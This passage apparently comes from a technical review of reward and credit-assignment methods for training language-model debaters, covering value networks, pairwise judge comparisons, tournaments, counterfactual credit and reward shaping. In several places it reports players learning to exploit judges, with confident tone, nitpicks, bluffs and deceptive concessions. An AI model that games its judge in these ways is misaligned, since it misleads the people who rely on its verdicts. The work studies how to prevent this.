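| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% |
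| PPO with values for tokens only | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from turn-level values, and the token corrections add a few points. On the science tasks, Turn-PPO reached 50.7% and VETTA 52.2%, compared with 38.1% for GRPO. On the shopping task, VETTA scored 76.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best method without a value network, which compares actions that different runs took in the same situation, scored 75.2% in an earlier paper.

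The smaller differences are uncertain. Chen and colleagues report variation over three rounds of sampling from each trained model, but not over separate training runs. One of their ablations suggests that runs vary a lot. On the shopping task, an agent that learned only from turn-level advantages succeeded 68.0% of the time when the network predicted only turn values, and 59.8% when it also predicted token values. For an agent that learned only from token-level advantages, predicting both kinds of value instead raised success from 44.8% to 67.4%.

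The value network can be small. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which reduced the time spent on the network by 87% on household tasks and 91% on shopping. Success rates were higher than with all 28 layers. Two layers may be enough to detect that an agent has found the right product, but they are probably not enough to detect that a rebuttal fails to answer an objection. Anyone training debaters would need to test this before using such a small network.

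### Reconciling the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups compared learned values with different alternatives. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that continuations worked better than learned values. Chen and colleagues compared learned values mainly with methods that give every turn the same credit or compare actions across runs, and did not test fresh continuations from each turn. Both groups also compared value networks with GRPO. PPO did better than GRPO in all four mathematics experiments, and turn-level value networks did better than GRPO on Sokoban and the science tasks. Token-level PPO had mixed results on the agent tasks. It did much worse than GRPO on Sokoban with additional rewards, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it also did worse in most categories of household task.

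The tasks also differ in how visible progress is. In Sokoban, the position of the boxes shows how close the agent is to a solution, and a household agent can see whether it is holding the right object. A half-finished proof or a list of clarifying questions gives fewer clues, and the value networks performed worse on these tasks. An unfinished debate is more like them, because predicting the winner depends on whether an argument has an answer that nobody has given yet.

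A debate, however, has only a few turns, and each may change the result considerably. A value function that makes one prediction per turn therefore doesn't have to detect the tiny differences between reasoning steps that the value network failed to detect in mathematics. It might well distinguish a serious objection from an empty one, though none of these experiments had an opponent trying to make the prediction wrong.

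## Rewarding individual comparisons

A value function must score an unfinished debate. Judging which of two arguments is better is often easier, and a trainer can turn that judgment directly into a reward. Whether the reward teaches a player to win debates depends on what the trainer compares, how much of the debate the judge sees, and which turns receive the reward.

### Choosing what to compare

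The cleanest comparison is between two replies that continue the same prefix, because earlier differences in the debate can't explain why one did better. Arnesen and colleagues built preference pairs of this kind from branched debates.

Comparing a turn with the opponent's turn in the same round requires no extra messages, because the judge only has to say who won the round. But one turn attacks the solution and the other defends it. If attacking is easier, critiques will win most rounds whatever their quality, and the trainer has to subtract a separate mean reward for each role. A critic can also win most rounds and still lose the debate. If it wins two rounds about notation and loses the third about the final answer, the judge will probably still accept the solution.

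A trainer can also compare the debate's result with the result it would have had without a given turn. If the turn is a critique, the second result could be the verdict on the solution alone.

With any of these targets, the judge can see either the turns alone or the finished debates. Comparing finished debates is a Monte Carlo method because the later turns and verdicts come from debates that were actually run, and only the ranking is added.

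Comparing turns without playing out the rest of the debate takes much less compute. With eight critiques of one solution, the judge can compare all 28 pairs before anyone has written a rebuttal. But this rewards the critic for writing a turn the judge prefers in isolation, rather than for winning the debate. Suppose a bold objection impresses the judge but has an easy answer, while a modest one has no good answer. The judge prefers the bold objection in 80% of side-by-side comparisons, but after the rebuttals, the critic wins 30% of debates with it and 60% with the modest one. Rewarding the comparisons therefore trains the critic to make bold objections, and more comparisons only make the trainer more certain of the wrong choice. Bootstrapping with a bad value function causes a similar error, because it also uses an unreliable early judgment in place of the debate's outcome.

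The problem mostly disappears when the critic speaks last, because a judge who reads the solution and two rival critiques then has everything the final verdict would depend on. The remaining difference is that the judge is asked which critique is better rather than whether the solution is right.

The reward should normally go only to the turns that the trainer compared. Suppose two debates share a solution but have different critiques, and the proposer loses the first debate and wins the second. The trainer should not reward the second rebuttal for beating the first, because it answered a different critique, which may have been easier to answer. The solution is the same in both debates, so comparing them gives no information about its quality. If the trainer instead adds the comparison reward to the critic's return, the reward also reaches the critic's earlier turns, which encourages the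 critic to steer debates towards rounds that it wins easily.

### The win-rate estimator

Suppose the trainer samples *K* messages from one prefix and plays each debate to its end, where $G_i$ is the player's result after message *i*. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if $G_i$ is higher than $G_j$, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. The win-rate advantage of message *i* is

$$\hat W_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

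which is the share of comparisons that it wins minus the share that it loses.

In the small debate, the critic wins 60% of debates after objecting and 20% after conceding. When one debate of each kind is compared, the objection does better with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, does worse with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and otherwise ties, so objecting scores 0.4 on average against conceding. Objecting scores 0 on average against another objection. Since the current critic objects half of the time, the expected score of objecting against the current policy is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.4 = +0.2, and that of conceding is −0.2. These scores equal the advantages calculated in the first section.

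The match occurs because the sign of $G_i - G_j$ equals $G_i - G_j$ when each result is either 0 or 1. $\hat W_i$ is then the message's own result minus the mean of the others, which is the leave-one-out advantage from the section on branching. If each debate gets a single win-or-loss verdict, switching to win rates changes only the description of the method.

With graded scores, taking only the sign of each comparison discards the size of the difference. Averaging more votes makes the ranking more reliable but the credits less faithful to the true advantages. Suppose the trainer averages so many votes that each debate's score equals its true winning probability, and the critic scores 0.4 or 0.8 after objecting and 0.1 or 0.3 after conceding. Every objection beats every concession, so objecting earns a credit of +0.5 against the current policy instead of +0.2. Answering always beats evading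 from the same prefix, so the proposer earns +0.5 for answering whether the critic objected or conceded, although the true advantage is 0.2 after an objection and 0.1 after a concession.

Ranking can also put the worse turn first. Suppose a nitpick always gets three votes out of eight, while a substantive objection gets all eight votes 30% of the time and two votes otherwise. The objection averages 0.475 of the votes and the nitpick 0.375. But the nitpick wins 70% of comparisons between them, so its win rate is 0.4 higher. A critic trained on win rates learns to get a few votes reliably, which Kenton and colleagues already saw with averaged votes.

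### Comparisons in tasks with many steps

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a single-author draft, Yu (2026) works out what training on win rates optimises when a task has many steps and the learner never sees a score. The experiments use simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, with no opponent and no debate.

In this method, eight runs start from the same state and continue independently. At a given step, the trainer compares every pair of runs still going, based on what happened from that step on. Each action's advantage is the average result of its comparisons. The runs share only their starting state, so the compared actions come from different situations, just as eight complete debates on one question contain critiques of eight different solutions.

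Yu proves that the average update from one run is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t\, w_t(G_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where the sum covers the steps that the run reaches. This is the ordinary policy gradient with two changes. The return $G_t$ becomes $w_t(G_t)$, the chance that it beats the return of another run still going at step *t*, minus the chance that it loses. The factor $q_t$ is the probability that at least one other run is still going. If each run reaches step *t* with probability $p_t$, then $q_t = 1 - (1-p_t)^{K-1}$. For debates of fixed length $q_t$ is 1. If half of all debates end before a certain turn, it is 0.5 with two debates per group and 0.99 with eight, so it matters only for small groups or very rare late turns.

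The strongest guarantees apply to deterministic tasks. If the outcome of every action is certain and the policy's later choices are fixed, the update ranks actions in the order of their true values. Training also reverses a small shift from the optimal policy towards a worse action. Debates don't meet these conditions, because the players sample their messages and the judge's votes vary. Randomness in the policy alone can cause errors, even in deterministic tasks. When Yu generated 300 random deterministic tasks with policies that chose at random, the update ranked 2.1% of action pairs in the wrong order.

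When outcomes are uncertain, the update favours actions that win more often over actions with a higher average outcome. In a test with five options, one option won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean because its rare losses were large. All 20 training runs with comparisons chose it, as did all 20 runs with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. All 20 runs that used the plain difference from the mean chose the option with the highest mean. Debate verdicts lie between 0 and 1, so a debate can't produce a loss 20 times the size of a normal win, but the nitpicking example shows that the problem can arise within that range.

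#### Removing the effect of the prefix

Comparing runs in different situations adds noise, which Yu reduces with a value model trained on the same comparisons. The model gives each situation a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which run will do better. The trainer subtracts this prediction from the observed comparison. The prediction depends only on the situations before the actions, so subtracting it as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the trainer updates the value model only after calculating the advantages for a batch.

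In the small debate, the proposer wins 40% of the time after an objection and 80% after a concession, so a reply to an objection scores 0.4 lower on average than a reply to a concession. Answering the objection raises the proposer's chance of winning to 60%. This is still 0.2 below the average after a concession, so the answer gets a raw score of −0.2 even though it is the better reply to the objection. Subtracting the predicted score of −0.4 gives +0.2, its true advantage.

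On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the value model raised the final score from 1,481 to 2,196. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the improvement was within the noise. When the trainer dropped the observed comparisons and took the whole advantage from a learned model, the policy learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse, finishing at 798 on HalfCheetah and 522 on Hopper. The model's accuracy at ranking situations stayed at about 67% throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. Yu concludes that the advantage must always contain the observed comparison, which is consistent with using a value function in debate only as a baseline.

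#### Which mistakes matter

Some labelling errors do little harm in theory. If a judge errs mainly on nearly equal pairs, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. If it tends to favour the item it reads first, shuffling the order makes that preference unrelated to the action. But if every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so an error rate of 25% halves it.

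The spacecraft experiments seem to support this. About a quarter of the labels were wrong in each noisy condition, but the final score was 258 with errors near ties, 250 with a preference for the first item and only 70 with uniform errors, compared with 262 with clean labels. Adding the value model raised the score with uniform errors to 259.

The theory explains only part of this result. A judge that follows the reading order half of the time reports the true comparison only in the other half, so the average signal also halves. Uniform errors and order bias therefore weaken the average update equally without changing its direction. Something else must explain why only uniform errors ruined training, perhaps how the noise spreads over actions and time. The pattern may not be general either. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum, the version with the value model scored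 −86 with clean labels, −101 with uniform errors, and −177 when an unsure judge picked the first item, though the last score had a very wide margin of error. For debate, shuffling the order of the two transcripts is still an easy precaution.

#### What the experiments found

Yu registered the main tests in advance and ran most of them with ten random seeds. On the spacecraft task, comparisons did as well as GRPO with real scores. Yu detected no difference on three other tasks, but the results varied too much between seeds to show that the methods were equivalent. PPO, which used real scores and a value network, reached 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the best result from Yu's comparison methods.

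Training a reward model on the same comparisons gave similar results overall. It scored lower on the spacecraft task (205 against 258), where the reward model could reproduce only 70% of the comparisons. The number of comparisons mattered less than how they were distributed across runs and steps. On HalfCheetah without the value model, comparing all pairs at every tenth step preserved 99% of the final score with a tenth of the labels. Comparing each run with one random partner at every step used more labels but preserved only 81%. With the value model, both methods of reducing labels lowered performance considerably.

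In the first of two experiments that used language models as judges, the judges read short descriptions of landings and either scored each one from 0 to 10 or compared them in pairs. They agreed with the true ranking in about 65% of direct comparisons, while their separate scores gave the right order in 55% to 57% of cases, counting ties as half. The stronger judge gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a score of 9, and about half of the pairs it scored were ties.

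In the second, a judge trained the policy to land on the left half of the pad, which the normal reward doesn't require. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of pairs. The first attempt still crashed in every episode, because an untrained policy only crashes and the judge couldn't tell a bad crash from a near miss. After Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, 99% of the episodes that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. Anyone training debaters should likewise test the judge on pairs of the weak critiques that appear early in training, because a judge that can tell an excellent critique from a very poor one may be unable to rank two poor ones.

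### Fitted strengths and tournaments

Comparing every pair of *K* replies takes *K*(*K* − 1)/2 judgments, which is 28 for eight replies and 120 for 16. If the judge compares only some of the pairs, raw win rates become misleading, because a reply compared only with weak ones can have the same win rate as a reply that beat strong ones.

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the strength of the rivals. It gives each reply a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that reply *i* beats reply *j* with probability $\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$. Trainers fit the strengths to the available comparisons. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, the model predicts that A beats C nine times out of ten, even if the judge never compared them. The assumption fails when the judge tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as may happen when arguments appeal to the judge in different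 ways. When the judge has compared every pair, fitted strengths and win rates rank the replies in the same order, so the model is useful mainly when comparisons are missing.

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this model to train single language models on mathematics and programming. They still rewarded correct answers when a group of attempts contained both correct and incorrect ones. When all attempts had the same result, which made the usual advantages zero, a judge compared their reasoning instead. It compared each new attempt with the best, the worst and the median of those already finished. For 16 attempts, this takes 42 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge could declare a tie, and the trainer shuffled the order of the two attempts. Zhou and colleagues report that this method improved results by an average of 7.6% over training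 on correct answers alone and made training 27% to 41% faster.

The same idea could let the players learn from some of the unanimous groups in debate training, which otherwise teach them nothing. If a critic loses all eight debates, a judge could still pick the critique that came closest to winning. But the reward would then depend on the judge's opinion of a critique that changed no verdict, and training would rely on the assumption that the judge favours the kinds of critiques that win.

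A knockout tournament is another way to reduce the number of comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write long research reports. The model wrote eight reports per question, and a judge compared them using a list of criteria. In the two-player version, the judge compares reports in pairs, and the winner of each pair earns a point and advances until one report remains, which takes seven judgments. The trainer repeats the tournament with new pairings, adds up each report's points and rescales the totals so that the highest-scoring report gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0.

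A reply's expected tournament points rise more steeply as its win probability increases. If its chances stay the same in every round, a reply that wins each match with probability 0.75 earns an average of 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ ≈ 1.73 points. A reply with a win probability of 0.5 earns 0.88, and one with a win probability of 0.25 earns 0.33. The strongest reply is therefore further above the middle one than the weakest is below it. This format rewards occasional excellence more than consistency, even before accounting for the stronger rivals that survivors face.

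| Training method | Score after first pass over the data | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score per report, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Two-player tournament, 3 repeats | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Two-player tournament, 4 repeats | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Four-player groups, 8 repeats | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Comparisons of either kind did much better than a single overall score, but it is less clear that tournaments beat win rates. The results go up and down with the number of repeats, even though more repeats should make the ranking less noisy. The best setting after the first pass was among the worst after the second, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Yang and colleagues report a final lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but they measure it against the win-rate method, and a method that scored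 each criterion separately did slightly better than that, with 50.7. The tournament score they use is also the best of ten settings.

Qwen2.5-72B supplied the training rewards and also judged the final reports. A policy that learned to exploit its preferences would have scored well in both training and the final evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reports were better or only matched that model's preferences.

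### When comparisons speed up exploitation

Kenton and colleagues tested comparisons in a setting where they could measure that distinction. In their single-player test, the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem, and only that solution got the reward of 1. They hoped that seeing a correct solution next to an incorrect one would make the judge harder to fool.

The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, where the judge read one solution at a time. The baseline used seven votes per solution instead of eight to make the number of judgments equal. Kenton and colleagues conclude that comparisons trained the model more efficiently towards the judge's preferences but didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation set, and they did not study the transcripts in detail.

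A likely reason is that most comparisons can't be decided on correctness. If 75% of solutions are correct and the two solutions in a pair are independent, both are correct or both are wrong in 62.5% of pairs, and at 90% accuracy this rises to 82%. Solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the real shares are higher. In these pairs, a judge that has to choose must go by something else, such as tone, length or layout.

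Separate votes give much less weight to features such as a confident tone than side-by-side comparisons do. Suppose the judge, voting on each solution separately, accepts a plainly written correct solution 90% of the time and a confident version of it 95% of the time. The average rewards differ by 0.05. If the judge instead compares the two side by side, it might prefer the confident version 80% of the time, which makes the average rewards 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is now 12 times as large, so the proposer will learn to sound confident much sooner, and it can later use the same tone to make wrong answers persuasive. In the baseline, noise would have hidden this small bias for a while, though the proposer would have learned it eventually.

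Reasoning Arena also got its extra signal from attempts with equal results, which apparently helped. It used comparisons only when the correct answer could not separate the attempts, so a preference for style could never outweigh correctness. Its main judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, was also a mathematics specialist, while the model being trained was a general model with 8 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, used no reference answers in the reward and deliberately chose a judge that the proposer would surpass.

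The finding that judges compare more accurately than they score doesn't contradict this result either. In Yu's tests, a program wrote the descriptions of the landings, so the policy could not add flattering words. In debate, the players write everything the judge reads. A format that is more accurate at the start of training may still lose accuracy faster once players adapt to it.

Allowing ties would relieve some of the pressure to choose on style if the judge were willing to declare them. A critic might also help by pointing out that a confident passage proves nothing. But the test involved a single player, and nobody has shown whether comparisons between whole debates would be harder to exploit.

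### Comparing with a debate without the turn

Counterfactual credit measures how much worse the result would have been without a player's contribution. Its two main examples for language models come from cooperative systems with reference answers.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained one model, the Thinker, to write notes on a mathematics problem and another, the Solver, to answer using those notes. The Solver also answers without the notes, and the Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the solo answer. If the Solver succeeds both times, the Thinker gets zero credit instead of sharing the reward.

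Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the average gradient unchanged, because that result doesn't depend on the notes. The solo result is therefore another baseline, which limits what the method can do about free-riding, where one model is rewarded for the other's work. Even with a shared reward, useless notes have zero advantage on average, so subtracting the solo result can reduce the noise but can't change the Thinker's training objective.

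Rewarding individual comparisons may not even reduce the noise. Suppose that in the small debate the critic would win 20% of the time if it said nothing. The critic's true gradient is 0.1, and the table gives the variance of its estimate from one debate.

| Subtracted from the verdict | Variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.090 |
| One verdict without the critique | 0.100 |
| Average of eight votes without the critique | 0.065 |
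| The critic's mean reward of 0.4 | 0.050 |

Using a single extra verdict as the baseline makes the estimate worse than using no baseline, because that verdict is also noisy. Even a precise estimate of the result with a silent critic is a worse baseline here than the critic's mean result, since the critic usually does better than silence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the variance falls only if the counterfactual is close enough to the best baseline.

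Their training method also subtracts the average credit of the four attempts at each problem, which already accounts for how well the Solver does alone on that problem. So the individual solo results add only noise to the Thinker's credit, apart from the effect of a function that compresses large differences.

When Li and colleagues used GRPO, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward by only 1.0 to 2.2 points with four different models on a test set of 500 mathematics problems. On a set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The Solver had no counterfactual, because without the Solver there is no answer to mark. Its reward mixed the joint and solo results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Thinker's credit.

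Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, compare a model with the group that came before it. Three copies of a small language model answer a question, and three others, called critics, read the answers and write their own. A critic in this cooperative debate revises answers and doesn't argue against anyone. Its advantage is

$$A = 2\,(\text{own correctness} - \text{share of first answers that were correct}) + \text{length reward}$$

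where the length reward favours short correct answers. A critic that is right after all three others were wrong gets +2, while one that is right after all three were right gets nothing for correctness.

The share of correct first answers is fixed before the critic writes, so it too is a baseline. Pulici and colleagues present its use as training critics to improve on the consensus, but the critic's average gradient still points towards answering correctly, whatever the others said. The baseline changes only the noise in the gradient and, if the ordinary method divides by the standard deviation, the weighting of questions.

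The complete system raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%. Without the counterfactual term it reached 41.1%, but the 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often their critics corrected wrong answers, which was on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested. This is also weak evidence, because the untrained model reached 18.5% in the same role and the best competing model reached 19.3%.

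To keep the counterfactual for a critique unbiased in an adversarial debate, the trainer must either ask the judge to evaluate the solution alone or have the proposer write a new second message without seeing a critique. Deleting the critique from a finished debate but keeping the rebuttal doesn't work, because the proposer wrote the rebuttal in answer to the critique, so the baseline would still depend on the turn being evaluated. For the last turn of a debate, removing the turn amounts to comparing the judge's opinions before and after it.

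### Payoffs on a contested subclaim

The rules of prover-estimator debate include a comparison with the opponent's turn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents this theoretical protocol, designed for arguments too long for a judge to check in full.

In earlier protocols of this kind, one player breaks a claim into parts and the opponent picks a part to challenge. A dishonest player can then split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both players know that it exists. The new protocol changes who has to find the mistake:

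1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The players repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. The human judgment determines the payoffs, which always add up to zero.

As a simplified example, suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a probability of 0.7 and the prover says that this is too low. The prover receives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 if it turns out to be false. If the true probability is 0.9, the prover gains 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2 on average, which equals the estimator's error. If the true probability is 0.7, the prover gains nothing on average. The prover therefore benefits only if it can find a subclaim on which the estimator is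 wrong and knows whether the estimate is too high or too low. Since neither player can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't show which of these probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. For example, if a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims to be true and each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.90. If the estimator puts each at 0.95 instead, the conclusion drops to 0.60, although each estimate is off by only 0.04. A prover can make its argument more stable by offering several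 independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim, but the protocol can't check that they are independent.

A verdict on one narrow subclaim helps with credit assignment because it tests one particular estimate by the opponent. It does not directly test the opponent's other estimates in that turn, but the opponent has a reason to be careful with all of them because the prover can pick any one. A trainer would still have to assign credit for how the prover divided up the original claim, possibly several turns before the final judgment. The theorems describe what happens when both players choose good strategies, but they do not show how a language model would learn such a strategy from a limited number of debates.

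## Using interim verdicts as rewards

After each turn of a debate, such as a solution, a critique or a rebuttal, the trainer can show the judge the transcript so far and ask who would win if the debate stopped there. The change in the judge's answer seems to measure what the turn achieved.

1. The proposer gives its solution, and the judge votes eight times on the solution alone. The critic's share of these votes is the first interim verdict.
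2. The critic attacks the solution, and the judge votes again on the longer transcript.
3. The trainer credits the critique with the critic's new share minus its old share.
4. The proposer replies, and the judge votes a third time, which gives the final verdict. The trainer credits the rebuttal with the change in the proposer's share.

This takes 24 votes instead of eight, but no extra messages. For questions with known answers, an answer checker can replace the judge and mark the current answer after each turn. The change in mark is +1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise.

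### How the changes add up

Let $J(h)$ be a player's interim verdict after prefix $h$. The last one, $J(h_{T+1})$, is the final verdict $G$. Adding up all the changes from turn $t$ onwards gives

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\left[J(h_{k+1}) - J(h_k)\right] = G - J(h_t)$$

because every verdict in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The trainer can therefore use the same votes in two very different ways.

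If a turn gets credit for its own change to the judge's opinion and for all later changes, its credit is the final verdict minus the judge's opinion before the turn. The judge formed that earlier opinion before the player wrote the message, so it is a baseline and doesn't bias the gradient even if it is inaccurate. But as with the silent-critic baseline in the previous section, a single interim vote can add more noise than it removes.

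If a turn gets credit only for how much it changes the judge's opinion, the credit is $J(h_{t+1}) - J(h_t)$. This is bootstrapping, with the judge's opinion after the turn replacing the outcome of the rest of the debate. It gives the correct gradient if that opinion equals the value of the new prefix, or differs from it by the same amount for every message the player might have written. For example, a judge can overrate every critique by ten points without harm, but if it overrates only bold critiques, it trains the critic to be bold.

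An interim verdict can differ from the value even if the judge makes no mistakes. The verdict estimates who would win if the debate ended there, while the value is the chance of winning if it continues. For example, an unanswered objection may look decisive even though the proposer has a good answer ready.

### Changes during the opponent's turns

The changes add up to the final verdict only if the sum includes those that happen during the opponent's turns. A trainer might leave these out to avoid penalizing a player for what its opponent does. Suppose a critic's objection raises its share of the votes from 0.4 to 0.7, the proposer's reply brings it back to 0.4, and the same thing happens with a second objection. The critic's total is zero if the proposer's turns are included. If only its own turns count, it earns 0.6 for two failed objections, and in a longer debate it could earn more by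 making more of them.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a well-known case of the same mistake. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

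### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$ and add the following reward whenever an action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them, and the reverse. They also prove that shaping rewards must have this form to be safe, unless one assumes more about the decision problem.

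For a debate, the state $s$ is the prefix and the potential $\Phi(s)$ is the interim verdict. The theorem is about optimal policies, and debaters in training are far from optimal. But Klassen notes a stronger result, that under any policy shaping lowers the expected return of each action from a state by exactly $\Phi(s)$. Since all the messages a player could write from one prefix lose the same amount, their advantages and the average policy gradient don't change.

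Without a discount, the guarantee holds only if every debate ends and the potential of a finished debate is zero. The last shaping reward is then $-J(h_T)$, and adding the verdict gives $G - J(h_T)$, the last change in the list. A debate trainer could easily break these conditions. For example, a small model might give the interim verdicts and a larger one the final verdict, $G$. If the trainer also has the small model score the finished debate and adds $J(h_{T+1}) - J(h_T)$ to $G$, the total is $G + J(h_{T+1}) - J(h_t)$. The players then learn to raise both models' scores, although the trainer meant the small model only as a guide.

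With a discount factor below 1, the new state's potential must be multiplied by that factor, as in the formula. Discounting the plain changes in potential is a different scheme that favours players who persuade the judge early.

The original theorem also assumes that the potential doesn't change over time. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change, which is useful if the judge is also being trained. The trainer still has to add and subtract the same number for each prefix. If it collects new votes each time, the two numbers cancel only on average, which adds noise.

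Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the theorem to general-sum stochastic games, in which several players act and their rewards need not add up to a constant. Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If the opponents' strategies are fixed, shaping changes a player's expected return by the same constant whatever strategy it chooses, much as in the single-player case, so its best response stays the same. The result does not guarantee that self-play will reach an equilibrium.

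Shaping that preserves the objective can still speed up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for learners that estimate each action's value, shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potential. Good interim verdicts, used as the potential, therefore give such a learner better initial estimates. In policy-gradient training, they provide a better baseline instead.

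### A tactic that pays off later

The two ways of assigning credit differ most when a turn looks bad at first and helps later. Suppose the critic speaks twice, and the judge initially gives it a 0.4 chance of winning. The critic can object at once, or concede first and attack in its second turn. For simplicity, the proposer's reply in between doesn't change the judge's estimate, and all figures are averages.

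| Critic's first turn | Opinion before | Opinion after first turn | Final verdict | Own change | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Concedes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The critic wins more often if it concedes first. Crediting all the changes favours conceding by the correct margin of 0.2, while crediting only the immediate change favours objecting by 0.3. If the critic currently chooses each opening half of the time, and a parameter like the one in the first section controls the choice, the true gradient is −0.05, away from objecting. Using only the immediate changes gives a gradient of +0.075, so training wrongly moves the critic towards objecting.

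The judge's starting opinion in this example, 0.4, is also far below the critic's real chance of winning before its first turn, which is 0.7 (the average of 0.6 and 0.8). Using 0.4 as a baseline therefore adds noise but no bias.

The critic's second turn has the opposite problem. After a concession, the attack raises the judge's opinion from 0.2 to 0.8 and earns +0.6, though part of that rise only recovers what the concession lost. Training therefore makes the critic better at attacking after a concession but less likely to concede.

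A trainer can compromise by multiplying the second change by $\lambda$, as in generalised advantage estimation with the judge as the value function. The reward is then $0.1 + 0.1\lambda$ for objecting and $-0.2 + 0.6\lambda$ for conceding, so conceding gets the higher reward only if $\lambda$ is above 0.6.

### When the bias helps

Crediting only immediate changes would probably have discouraged the concede-then-attack tactic that Wells and colleagues observed, because the critic would have lost votes as soon as it conceded. Whether the tactic should be discouraged depends on why conceding works.

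A critic might concede that the first nine steps of a proof are correct so that the judge concentrates on the tenth, where the error is. The judge's opinion of the solution rises for a while, then falls. This concession is accurate and makes the judge's task easier, so penalising it is a mistake. But the penalty is useful if a concession works by leading the proposer to write a careless reply, or by making the later attack look reluctant and fair. The interim verdicts could be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in both cases, so the trainer can't tell from them which kind of concession it is discouraging.

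Immediate credit also encourages other misleading tactics. Suppose a bluff raises the critic's share of the votes from 0.4 to 0.7, and the proposer then exposes it, leaving the critic with 0.2. The bluff earns +0.3 if it is credited with only the immediate change, but −0.2 if it is credited with the total change. As with a bootstrapped value function, the immediate credit comes before the refutation. Waiting until after the opponent's next reply would penalise this bluff, but it would still penalise a concession that doesn't help the critic until its next turn.

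For these reasons, the bias is a poor safeguard against deceptive concessions. The trainer could instead give the proposer the last word or penalise a critic for contradicting its earlier turn. Both changes target the tactic directly, and the trainer can still credit turns with the final verdict.

### Scoring every round in cooperative debate

Three published methods score answers during a cooperative debate. All three train on questions with known answers, though only two use those answers directly as rewards. Known answers make the interim scores more trustworthy than the verdicts of a judge that the players are trying to persuade.

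#### Adding up scores

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained small language models to discuss school mathematics problems and questions about whether one text implies another. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. For agent $a$ at turn $t$, out of $A$ agents and $T$ turns, the main reward is

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}}\left(v_{t,a} + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} v_{k,j}\right)$$

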